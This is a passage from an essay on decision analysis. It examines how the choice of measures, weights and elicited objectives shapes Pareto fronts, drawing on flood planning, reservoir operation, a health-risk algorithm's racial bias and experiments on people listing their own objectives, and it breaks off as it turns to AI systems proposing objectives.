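This is because dominance depends only on the order of the scores. Let g be a strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then

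g(fᵢ(x)) ≤ g(fᵢ(y)) exactly when fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y),

and the same holds for strict inequalities. Every comparison between two options comes out as before, so the front contains the same options. In the flood example, squaring turns expected damage of 9, 4, 2 and 5 million euros a year into 81, 16, 4 and 25, and the wall still dominates the wetland.

Rescaling does affect weighting. A council that multiplies damage by 10, adds the cost and chooses the lower total will build the wall. If it multiplies the squared damage by 10 instead, it will build the reservoir, because the reservoir then totals 120 and the wall 200. A price for damage is meaningful only on the scale people used when they stated it.

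### Weights inside a sum

The result about rescaling covers changes to a finished measure, but not changes to the parts that the analyst adds up to get it. Most measures are sums over people, places, years or possible futures, and every sum contains weights, even if all the weights are 1.

Counting flooded households instead of euros of damage changed the front in the flood example from A, B and C to A, B and D. To see why, suppose each flooded household loses 10,000 euros on average and the rest of the damage falls on the industrial estate. Money in the table is in millions of euros, and the last four columns are yearly figures.

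| Plan | Cost | Households flooded | Household losses | Estate losses | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, minor repairs | 10 | 300 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9 |
| B, a wall | 40 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| C, a reservoir | 80 | 160 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| D, a restored wetland | 45 | 150 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Now let w be the weight on a euro that a household loses, compared with a euro that a business on the estate loses. Flood harm is then w times household losses plus estate losses:

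- A: 3w + 6
- B: 2w + 2
- C: 1.6w + 0.4
- D: 1.5w + 3.5

With w = 1 this is the original measure, and the wall dominates the wetland. When w is above 3, the wetland leaves less harm than the wall and joins the front. When w is 31 or more, the wetland also does at least as well as the reservoir for less money, so the reservoir drops off the front. Counting only households is the extreme case, where the estate has no weight.

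A council might well choose a weight of 4, because a family that loses 10,000 euros of uninsured furniture probably suffers more than a company that loses 10,000 euros of stock. It might also choose 1. The choice determines whether the wetland is on the front. An analyst can publish the whole front without weighing cost against damage and still have weighed the town's people against one another when measuring damage.

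Counting households implicitly gives each one the same weight, so a home with a damp carpet counts as much as one with water up to the ceiling. The euro total distinguishes between them, but it also gives more weight to a household with expensive belongings than to a poorer one that loses everything.

The analyst could avoid choosing w by listing household losses and estate losses as separate objectives. Any plan that was on the front for some positive w would stay on it, because a plan that dominated it on the separate losses would also dominate it on the weighted total. In this example, all four plans would be on the front. But households also differ from one another, and a separate objective for each of 300 households would leave almost every plan undominated, so the analyst has to add up losses at some level.

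This problem affects real projects whose designers deliberately avoided setting weights. In *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)*, Campion, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) draw Irish parliamentary constituencies by computer. Irish law calls for equal representation, respect for county boundaries and regard for geography, but doesn't rank these aims numerically. The team calls the ranking a normative question, so they compute a Pareto front for County Cork on equal representation and compactness instead of choosing one set of weights.

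Their measure of unequal representation takes the percentage by which each constituency's population per seat differs from the national average, ignores the sign, and adds up the results. Imagine two equally compact maps, each with five constituencies of the same size. On the first map, one constituency is 10 percent too large, another is 10 percent too small, and the other three are exactly right. On the second, two are 6 percent too large, two are 6 percent too small, and one is exactly right. The first map has the lower sum, 20 against 24, so it dominates the second. If the analyst squares each percentage before adding, the second has the lower sum, 144 against 200, and dominates the first. (Squaring the finished sum would have changed nothing.)

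Campion and colleagues use a linear penalty because it is simple, and write that choosing a squared one would amount to a constitutional interpretation, which they consider outside the scope of their work. A linear penalty is also an interpretation, since it treats one constituency 10 percent off as exactly as bad as ten constituencies 1 percent off. The Irish constitution requires the ratio of members to population to be the same throughout the country "so far as it is practicable", which supports either reading. Their sum also gives every constituency equal weight, whatever its population, so a 5 percent error in a three-seat constituency matters as much as one in a five-seat constituency with far more residents.

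They expect the front to change shape under other penalties, so they don't recommend a particular map. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't restore any map that the linear penalty has removed.

### Adding up possible futures

Analysts add up damage across years and possible outcomes in the same way. A discount rate gives each year a weight, and it can change the front when one plan prevents damage early and another prevents it late. Expected damage weights each outcome by its probability, so a flood that costs 1 million euros every year counts the same as one that costs 100 million once a century on average.

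When nobody knows the probabilities, analysts have several other ways to combine results across futures. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, break these methods into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record for each future, such as the damage, whether the damage is acceptable, or the regret. Regret is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for that future. The analyst then selects which futures to count and combines their recorded values into one number.

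Suppose three plans cost the same, and their damage in millions of euros depends on whether the coming decades are dry, normal or wet.

| Plan | Dry | Normal | Wet | Mean | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 | 12 | 5.0 | 12 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 7 | 6 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 | 9 | 3 |

X has the lowest mean damage, Y has the least damage in its worst future, and Z has the smallest maximum regret. The plans cost the same, so the front for cost and damage contains only one of them, and which one depends on the method of combining the futures. McPhail and colleagues associate each method with a degree of risk aversion. An analyst who picks a method therefore also picks an attitude to risk, which the instrumental view would leave to the council.

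### Four formulations for the Red River

An analyst who picks a formula to match the council's stated level of caution can go badly wrong, as Quinn and colleagues found in a study of the four largest reservoirs in the Vietnamese part of the Red River basin. These reservoirs generate hydropower, supply water to farms and help protect Hanoi from floods. The aims conflict, because keeping a reservoir full generates more power but leaves less room for flood water.

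They used a computer to search for good operating policies. A policy here is a rule that sets each reservoir's daily release according to how full all four reservoirs are, how much water is flowing in and the time of year. The historical record covers only 51 years, so they tested policies on thousands of years of artificial river flows that resemble it statistically. Every measure had the same general form:

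J = Ψᵢ[Φₜ[g(t, i)]]

Here g(t, i) is the outcome on day t of simulated future i, such as the amount of electricity generated. Φ combines the days of one future into a single number, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Ψ then combines these numbers across futures, for instance by taking the mean or the worst. People who agree about the aims can still disagree about g, Φ and Ψ.

Quinn and colleagues compared four formulations of the same three aims:

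| Formulation | Simulated futures | Hydropower and water shortage | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 futures of 20 years | Average over the days, then the worst future | Average daily flood penalty, then the worst future |
| Worst first percentile | 1,000 futures of 1 year | Average over the days, then the worst 1 percent level | Peak of the 100-year flood, and how long high water lasts in the worst 1 percent of years |
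| Expected value | 1,000 futures of 1 year | Average over the days, then over the futures | The same peak, and how long high water lasts on average |
| Expected value with variability | 1,000 futures of 1 year | As for expected value, plus the variability of hydropower from year to year | As for expected value |

The 100-year flood is a level that the river has a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any year. The last three formulations also required this flood to stay below the top of Hanoi's dikes, at 13.4 metres.

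The worst-case formulation was meant to be the most cautious about floods, because Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies. Its flood penalty was zero up to a river level of 6 metres, rose steadily up to 11.25 metres, and then followed a fourth-power curve to steer the optimization away from policies that let the river approach the top of the dikes.

Quinn and colleagues then scored the policies from each formulation on the measures from all the others, first with the original flows and then with a new set with 100 times as many futures. Several of the worst-case policies failed to protect Hanoi from the 100-year flood. But the worst-case policies did well on hydropower under every formulation's measure of it.

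The problem was in Φ, which scored each future by its average over 20 years. Ψ then took the worst of the 50 scores. This guarded against bad 20-year periods, but not against the bad days from which Hanoi needed protection, because a bad flood could disappear into the average if the other years were dry. For example, a river level of 8.1 metres has a penalty of 30,000 a day. A hundred such days every year for 20 years add up to 60 million, the same as ten days of severe flooding at 6 million a day. The measure can therefore give the same score to a river that is often slightly high and one that is usually low but occasionally disastrous.

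This left room for policies that favoured hydropower. One compromise policy from the worst-case formulation kept the large reservoirs full to generate electricity and released little water early in the monsoon. It seems to have relied on a small reservoir, Thac Ba, to catch the floods. When the large reservoirs were full, they had to spill, and water sometimes flowed over Hanoi's dikes while the smaller reservoirs still had room.

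The fourth-power penalty could let a few extreme days dominate the score, so most policies scored worse on the fresh flows, and some that had ranked badly now ranked well. This happened even to policies from the other formulations, which had never been optimized for that penalty. Quinn and colleagues therefore attribute these changes to the measure and conclude that the trade-offs on the original worst-case front may have been inaccurate.

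The comparison doesn't isolate one cause, because the formulations differed in several ways. The worst-case formulation was the only one without a limit on the 100-year flood, so it is unsurprising that some of its policies exceeded the limit used in the others. But the missing limit can't explain everything, because even the worst-case policy with the best flood score sent water over the dikes more often than the best flood policy from the percentile formulation, although this was rare for both. The percentile formulation measured flood peaks directly, so the search favored policies that lowered them.

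The percentile policies protected better against floods but generated less hydropower on average than the expected-value policies. Among the percentile policies, the one with the lowest flood peaks kept the river at Hanoi moderately high for much of the monsoon, which puts pressure on the dikes for longer. Simulation cannot settle whether to accept these drawbacks, because that depends on what people want from the river.

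Consulting people had not prevented the mistake. Vietnam's committee for flood and storm control had suggested the penalty function, and stakeholders had supplied the alarm levels. The public bodies involved had plenty of authority to choose a measure but no easy way to know what policies it would produce, so the complaint here is about error, not legitimacy.

### Testing rival framings

Quinn and colleagues recommend doing this kind of comparison routinely, and call the method rival framings. It has four steps:

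1. Write several formulations of the same problem, each with a plausible set of measures.
2. Search for the best options under each one.
3. Score all the options on the measures from every formulation, using simulated futures that the search did not use.
4. Pick a few options and look at how they actually behave.

The third step exposed the failure at Hanoi. If the analysts had used only the worst-case measures, the policies would have looked acceptable. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies*, an earlier account of the Red River work, report that how well policies held up on new flows depended at least as much on how the objectives were formulated as on how well they were optimized.

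The method can require a lot of computation. The search took 400,000 hours of processor time for the worst-case formulation and 1.7 million hours for the other three together. Most of the computation goes into finding new options, so a town with four flood plans can simply score them in a spreadsheet on as many measures as it likes. But if it skips the search, it may miss a better policy that one of the formulations would have found.

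Somebody still has to choose which framings to compare. All four for the Red River used the same three aims, so comparing them would not have shown the effect of leaving out, for example, the people living near the reservoirs. Quinn and colleagues also assumed in all four that river flows would follow the same statistical pattern in future. They say they did so to study the framing separately from other uncertainties.

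The method also doesn't determine which formulation is best. It showed that the worst-case policies were bad at preventing the 100-year flood, but somebody who cared mainly about hydropower might have liked them. We can call them a failure only if we know that the ministry wanted to be cautious about floods.

### Health costs as a measure of health needs

The choice of measure can change who gets help. American hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used product that predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

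Obermeyer and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They report that the software did not use race and that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients' medical costs averaged $1,801 a year less than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score at which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

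The best-known result is that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It does not show the effect of replacing cost with a better measure. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year in question, which would not have been available to software making predictions beforehand.

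They also trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different quantity, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each one scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of this group when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The change from 14.1 to 26.7 percent nearly doubles the share, and although it is smaller than the famous figure, it is a better estimate of the effect of the choice of measure.

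The software ranks patients on a single score and doesn't compute a Pareto front, but a hospital could still compare these algorithms. The patients whom the total-cost algorithm selected accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs and 10.5 percent of active chronic conditions. Those whom the avoidable-cost algorithm selected accounted for 14.2 percent of costs and 13.0 percent of conditions. Neither algorithm dominates the other if the hospital wants to reach both patients with high costs and patients with many illnesses. The total-cost algorithm is better if the hospital measures success only by costs, and the avoidable-cost algorithm is better if it considers only illnesses.

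The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new measure that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. The new measure reduced the bias by 86 percent "according to one measure". Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84 percent. Both figures describe the revised algorithm's performance and don't show how many hospitals adopted it.

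The case has since become a standard warning. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses it to explain why developers should ask whether the quantity they predict is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* also cites it, and reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. Such a review could miss a similar problem if it checked only whether race was an input, because the bias in this case came from the quantity the software predicted.

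### How to check a measure

Social scientists have long had methods for finding faults like this. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought them together for people who build computer systems. They use the term "construct" for a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or teaching ability. To operationalize a construct is to measure it through something observable, such as costs or test scores, and this always depends on assumptions. They argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization.

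One check is whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

A measure can also be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity.

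| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income is a plausible measure of social status, since it usually ranks a chief executive above a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | Health costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
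| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Predicted health costs were strongly related to race |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to calculate it? | Black and White patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Income mostly reproduces the known link between status and health, though wealthy students with low incomes are exceptions |
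| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools taught to the test when officials judged teachers by pupils' scores |

Several of these checks would have raised doubts about the flood penalty for Hanoi. An engineer checking content validity could have asked whether a 20-year average captures what people fear about floods. Comparing that average with the 100-year flood level, as Quinn and colleagues did, tests convergent validity.

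These checks can give false reassurance when two measures agree only because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of risk scores for criminal defendants that all treat arrests as a measure of crime. The last aspect, consequences, isn't purely technical. They say that assessing it requires people to ask what kind of world they want to live in, which a statistician can't decide for them.

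### Errors and disagreements

An instrumentalist could object that these stories are about technical errors and have little to do with values. A competent analyst would have noticed that costs depend on access to care, or that averages hide floods, so the solution is more skill.

Some measures are plainly wrong in this sense. Jacobs and Wallach describe Britain's Universal Credit, a welfare payment that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone paid 1,000 pounds on 30 March and another 1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn 2,000 pounds a month and lose benefits. That figure is wrong however generous one thinks welfare should be. The worst-case flood measure was a similar mistake, given that the ministry wanted caution about floods.

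Other disputes continue after everyone has understood the facts. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software that the American justice system uses to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Angwin and colleagues investigated it and called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than White defendants. The manufacturer replied that it was fair because a high-risk label meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

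Both sides had a sensible measure of fairness, but a system like this can't generally satisfy both measures when the groups have different rates of rearrest. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will be rearrested and 20 of 100 in another, and that in each group the software labels 80 percent of those who will be rearrested as high-risk, along with 20 percent of those who won't. The two groups then have the same error rates. In the first group the label applies to 50 people, 40 of whom are rearrested, so it is right 80 percent of the time. In the second it applies to 32 people, 16 of whom are rearrested, so it is right 50 percent of the time.

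Better statistics can't determine which measure to use. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about which idea to measure, and say the second kind are about values. They think this dispute was about what fairness is, and that conducting it in mathematics made it harder for the people affected to take part.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people who favour a measure would give it up if they knew exactly how it worked. A welfare official would surely stop counting two months' wages as one month's. But a councillor who wants to count households because everyone's home matters equally would not change her mind on learning that the industrial estate loses more money.

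In the health case, predicted cost is a poor measure if the aim is to find the sickest patients, because it depends on access to care. But Obermeyer and colleagues considered predicting cost reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and they thought any of their three measures could be justified. An analyst who rejects total cost still has to choose between avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and that choice changes which patients get extra care.

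The objection is therefore right about some bad measures, possibly including the ones that make the news. It doesn't apply to the choice between euros and households, because both measures can be accurate and pass every technical check yet give different fronts.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls empirical claims that depend on choices like this "mixed", meaning that at least one of their terms can't be defined without a value judgment. "Commuting makes people's lives go worse" is a mixed claim because testing it requires both data and some idea of what makes a life go well.

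"The wall leaves less flood harm than the wetland" is a mixed claim too. It is true if harm means euros of damage (4 million against 5 million) and false if it means flooded households (200 against 150). When an analyst reports that the wall dominates the wetland, the statement looks like arithmetic, and the arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on a value judgment to measure harm in euros.

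Alexandrova wants scientists who make mixed claims to state the value judgments openly, check whether anyone disputes them, and consult the people affected. She doesn't want them to stop making such claims, which would mean giving up on much of what people want to know. For the flood plans, the analyst could show the council both columns and ask which one it means by harm. The council may well say it cares about both, and about other things it hadn't mentioned.

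## Whether people can list their own objectives

A councillor who sees two measures of flood harm may say she cares about both. She may also care about things nobody has measured, and the analyst has to rely on her to mention them. On the instrumental view, the ends come from the decision maker, so she must have some and be able to say what they are. In experiments, people leave out about half of the objectives that they later say matter to them.

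### Listing objectives, then ticking them

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people list their own objectives. In their first experiment, 84 MBA students imagined that they were about to choose an MBA programme, a decision they had all made in real life not long before. Each student went through four steps:

1. Write down every objective that is relevant to the choice.
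2. Read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and tick the relevant ones.
3. Match the ticked objectives to the ones written in step 1. One written objective can match several on the master list.
4. Rank the ten most important objectives.

Sixty-two students filled in the forms correctly. On average they wrote down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6 on the master list. They had thought of 6.0 of the ticked objectives themselves and recognized the other 7.6 only when they saw the list. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10 percent had missed the one they ranked first.

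The students may have rushed, since they could leave as soon as they finished. Bond and colleagues reply that, if so, the students who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognized the most, but they found no such pattern. This reply is weak, because a student with many objectives would probably both write more and miss more, which could hide the effect of haste. Their third experiment is a better answer. MBA students who were choosing summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people.

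Students who rank objectives right after matching them know which ones they thought of, and may rank those higher to look competent. To avoid this, Bond and colleagues had the executive MBA students in their second experiment wait a week before ranking their top ten.

| Experiment | Usable answers | Items on master list | Ticked | Thought of unaided | Only recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 28 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
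| MBA programme, ranked a week later | 70 | 31 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship, after a week's thought | 28 | 29 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

After the week's wait, 35 percent of the executive students gave their top rank to an objective they had not thought of themselves. In the internship experiment, students rated the objectives they had thought of at 7.4 out of 9 for importance and those they had only recognized at 6.8.

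Bond and colleagues conclude that people omit nearly half of their objectives and that the omitted ones are almost as important as the rest. The second conclusion needs qualification. In the first experiment, students ticked 13.6 objectives on average, 7.6 of which they had missed. If importance had not affected what they remembered, they would have missed about 2.8 of their top five objectives, but they missed 1.4. People are therefore better at naming what matters most to them than the second conclusion suggests, although missing more than a quarter of the top five is still a serious failure.

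"Half" is also a share of the items on a master list, not of a person's ends, and Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means objectives from fundamental ones. The internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and for most students the first probably matters because of the second. A student who forgets the résumé but remembers the job offers may have omitted nothing that would change a Pareto front. On the other hand, the students matched objectives generously. One counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as the same objective as "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers", which made that student's own list look more complete than it was.

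None of the experiments tested whether people with incomplete lists make worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge.

### Twelve executives

Keeney, whose value-focused thinking relies on such interviews, had seen a similar gap in his consulting work. The disc-drive maker Seagate Technology had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company, Seagate Software. In 1995 he began interviewing 12 of its executives for about an hour each. He asked what they hoped for the company, then about areas they had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders and society. Afterwards he sent each of them a written list to correct.

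Combining the lists gave 39 objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent, and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

The executives were motivated and had plenty of time and a skilled interviewer, so it is hard to blame the students' results on laziness. But agreeing to a list in a meeting is a weaker test than ticking items in private. The interviews covered society, yet only one of the 12 executives named an objective for it, to be "a good corporate citizen". The other 11 can hardly have forgotten about society if Keeney had just raised it. They may have accepted the objective in the meeting because few managers would openly oppose good citizenship.

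Three of the 39 objectives each came from only one executive. If Keeney had interviewed 11 people instead of 12, the company might have adopted slightly different objectives and been just as satisfied with them.

### Which prompts help

In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tried several ways to help people list more objectives. In one experiment, completed by 158 new MBA students, participants were given blank lines, category names or sample objectives before writing anything.

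Students given blank lines listed an average of 9.2 objectives, while those given category names, such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs", listed 12.7. When they turned to the master list, students in each group recognized an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. The category names seem to have led students to write more specific objectives without covering more of what mattered to them.

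Sample objectives didn't help. Students who saw four samples on the page listed about 10.5 objectives after an adjustment for those samples, which was not reliably more than students with blank lines listed. They also missed more objectives, 10.8 on average. Psychologists have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, and Bond and colleagues think the samples may have anchored the students in this way. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

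In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, and each then received one of six requests. The simplest was to review their lists and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a challenge, warning students that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much effort.

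| Request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any, with category names | 3.56 |

The warning made by far the largest difference. Only 20 percent of students added anything when asked simply to review their lists, compared with 88 percent of those who also read the warning. Asking for a larger number produced more objectives, though students fell well short of nine. Adding category names to the warning made no reliable difference. No group received a target without the warning, so the experiment didn't test whether "add nine more" would have worked alone.

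The students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones, at 7.2 and 7.3 out of 9. But most of them had just read that the objectives people miss are equally important, which makes the ratings less convincing.

Bond and colleagues had expected category names to help more because they thought people focus on one type of objective and neglect the others. To support this, they divided the master lists from their 2008 experiments into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had thought of unaided. In the first experiment, students had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. The expected averages were 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference.

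But ranking the categories by how many objectives a student remembered in each produces gaps like these by chance. Suppose a student has 12 relevant objectives, three in each category, and remembers six of them at random. The student will remember an average of 1.5 objectives per category, but 2.36 in the best category and 0.64 in the worst. These gaps are slightly larger than the ones Bond and colleagues found, so their analysis is little evidence that people think too narrowly.

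### Recovering objectives or creating them

The results fit two accounts of what happens when people read a master list of objectives. On the recovery account, people already have stable objectives but forget some of them, and a good prompt reminds them. On the construction account, reading the list helps create the objectives they then select. For example, a student who has never thought about meeting interesting people during an internship might read the phrase, like the sound of it and tick the box.

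Bond and colleagues write that people may recall objectives that already exist in their minds or construct them from more general knowledge.

Several of their findings suggest that the list helped students recall objectives they already had. The warning contained no objectives, yet students who read it found almost three more on their own. The students in the first two experiments had already chosen an MBA programme, and it is unlikely that many of them first thought about location when they saw it on a list. They also left about half of the master list unticked, so they were not accepting everything on it.

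Students who had missed objectives usually blamed their own thinking. In a pretest about buying a poster, one wrote that they "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". But the students had already read in the question that people are often surprised by how many objectives they fail to list, and this wording invited such explanations.

Bond and colleagues also consider whether students ticked extra items to appear thorough. They answer that the forms were anonymous and that people would hardly give high ratings to objectives they had added for show. This is a good argument that the students weren't pretending, but it doesn't show that they already had these objectives, because someone can form an objective on the spot and sincerely rate it 8 out of 9.

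A better test would add to the master list an objective that nobody holds, then count how many people tick it. Bond and colleagues came close in the internship experiment when they asked students to rate, along with their own objectives, one that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees". It scored only 2.9, so the students were reading carefully and did not rate everything highly. But it was not on the list they ticked, so nobody knows how many would have ticked it.

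How freely people tick also affects how much they seem to have forgotten. For the same decision, one group of MBA students ticked an average of 13.6 items on a list of 28, and a later group ticked 18.0 on another list of 28. In the internship experiment, only five people ticked "helps me improve my communication skills", but its average rating was 4.7. Even if all five had rated it 9, the other students would have given it an average of about 3.8 after choosing not to tick it. A tick therefore shows that an objective mattered enough to tick that day, but people can leave objectives unticked that still matter to them.

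### Research on constructed preferences

The construction reading draws on broader research on how people value things. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews studies in which two ways of asking for a preference should give the same answer but systematically do not. In the classic example, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, then put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if how people rank the options depends on how the researcher asks.

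Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, argue that people often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information, so they construct preferences in ways that depend on the task. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, describe measuring preferences as more like architecture than archaeology. They propose a "building code", guidelines for avoiding faults while people are forming their answers.

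This research is mostly about how people compare options, or how much of one thing they would give up for another, so it is weaker evidence about which objectives they have. A student might have cared about salary and location for years without ever deciding how much salary a good location is worth. The recovery reading could then be right about her objectives even if the construction reading is right about her weights.

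If people still hold an objective some time after reading it on a list, that may not show they held it beforehand. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, proposed that people spontaneously form valuations when they see the levels of a product's attributes, and that these valuations then protect them from the influence of context. In their experiments, people who saw the levels before being asked to choose were indeed less affected by how the researchers framed the choice. People might likewise form an objective when they read it on a list and still hold it days later. The week's wait in the second MBA experiment reduced the temptation to look competent, but it could not rule out that participants formed their objectives while reading the list.

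One of the context effects that Carlson and Bond weakened is asymmetric dominance, in which an option that is worse than one alternative but not the others draws people towards the alternative that beats it. Analysts can cause this effect by keeping dominated options in the table. In the original flood table, only the wall dominates the wetland, so showing the wetland to the council could make the wall look better, even if the council never considers building the wetland.

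Past choices would be more informative than later ratings. If the students who recognized "geographic location" only on the master list were more likely than students who never ticked it to have chosen schools in places they liked, then location probably mattered to them before the experiment. The students in the first two MBA experiments had already chosen their schools, so Bond and colleagues could have collected this evidence, but they report no such comparison.

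On present evidence, recovery seems the better explanation for familiar personal decisions, but construction seems a stronger rival when people face something new. Seagate Software was newly formed when Keeney began his interviews, so its executives could hardly have forgotten settled aims for the whole company. A council planning its first flood scheme is probably more like those executives than like a student who has just chosen a school.

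### Later tests with the public

In *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019) report a Swiss experiment on public decisions like the council's. They asked 71 stakeholders in five decisions about regional wastewater systems what mattered to them. With simple brainstorming, people listed only 3.3 objectives each on average, and they again missed some that they later considered important.

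Haag and colleagues tried category names, a task in which people took someone else's perspective, and a master list. Only the master list made a substantial difference, raising the average to 12 objectives. These results, from outside business schools, partly support the 2008 and 2010 results, including the finding that category names do little.

The study doesn't show whether people need a specific reminder before they remember an objective, or whether they adopt reasonable suggestions about a subject they had seldom considered. None of the three interventions was a warning without suggestions, which would have been useful because anything people added would at least have been in their own words.

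Haag and colleagues also found that five to nine people were enough to produce the 30 to 38 distinct objectives collected for each decision, and that further participants added nothing new. But people who choose from the same master list tend to repeat one another, so the lack of new objectives may be due as much to the list as to the range of objectives the public holds. If so few people are enough, that would help a small town with little money for consultation.

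Researchers are still looking for prompts that don't tell people what to think. Aubert, McConville and colleagues (*Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, 2022) designed a card game for generating objectives in wastewater planning. They tested it on only ten students and called for larger studies with control groups, so its effect on people's lists is still uncertain.

### Who writes the prompt

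Suppose two analysts each prepare a master list of objectives for the residents of the flood town, and only one list includes "protect wildlife habitat." Many residents who see that list tick habitat, so the analyst adds it as an objective and the wetland appears on the Pareto front. Residents who see the other list never mention habitat, so the wetland is not on the front.

On the recovery reading, the second analyst did not remind the residents of something they cared about. On the construction reading, the first analyst may have helped create the concern. In both cases, the Pareto front depends on who wrote the list. An AI tool could also write it, since INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) reports that such tools can suggest viable objectives.

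An instrumentalist can accept the recovery reading fairly easily, because reminding people of their own ends still serves those ends. Even then, the analyst has some power, because the analyst reminds people only of what he or she thought to include. The construction reading is harder to reconcile with the instrumental view, because if some objectives don't exist until somebody asks about them, a prompt can't simply collect them.

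Not prompting people also influences which objectives they list. Without prompts, the students would have left out half of their objectives, and which half depended on what happened to come to mind.

The order of the prompts can limit the analyst's influence. Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write their own lists alone, then try to roughly double them, and only then look at a ready-made list. In a group, each member should do this before any discussion. An analyst could also record the stage at which each objective appeared. If habitat appeared only after residents saw the ready-made list, the council could ask them about it again, perhaps with drawings of the plans, before relying on it.

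These precautions produce a long list, which someone then has to shorten. A front for the 14 or so objectives that the students ticked would usually eliminate very few options, and Bond and colleagues expect analysts to be selective. In their illustration, a full set of 30 objectives might supply eight for screening out obviously inferior options and five for formally comparing those that remain. If the analyst chooses these alone, even after months of consultation, the front may still omit the wetland although residents listed habitat among the 30 objectives.

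## Whether an AI that proposes objectives still supplies only means

A town that cannot pay for months of consultation could ask an AI system to help with its list of objectives. Suppose the system computes the Pareto front for the flood plans without setting any weights, and the councillors choose from it. Whether the AI supplies only means still depends on where the list came from, even though this looks like the division of labour that the instrumental view recommends, with the AI as the analyst. The list has four main possible origins.

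| What the AI does | What the council does before it sees the front |
|---|---|
| Computes a front from the council's list | Writes the objectives and defines the measures |
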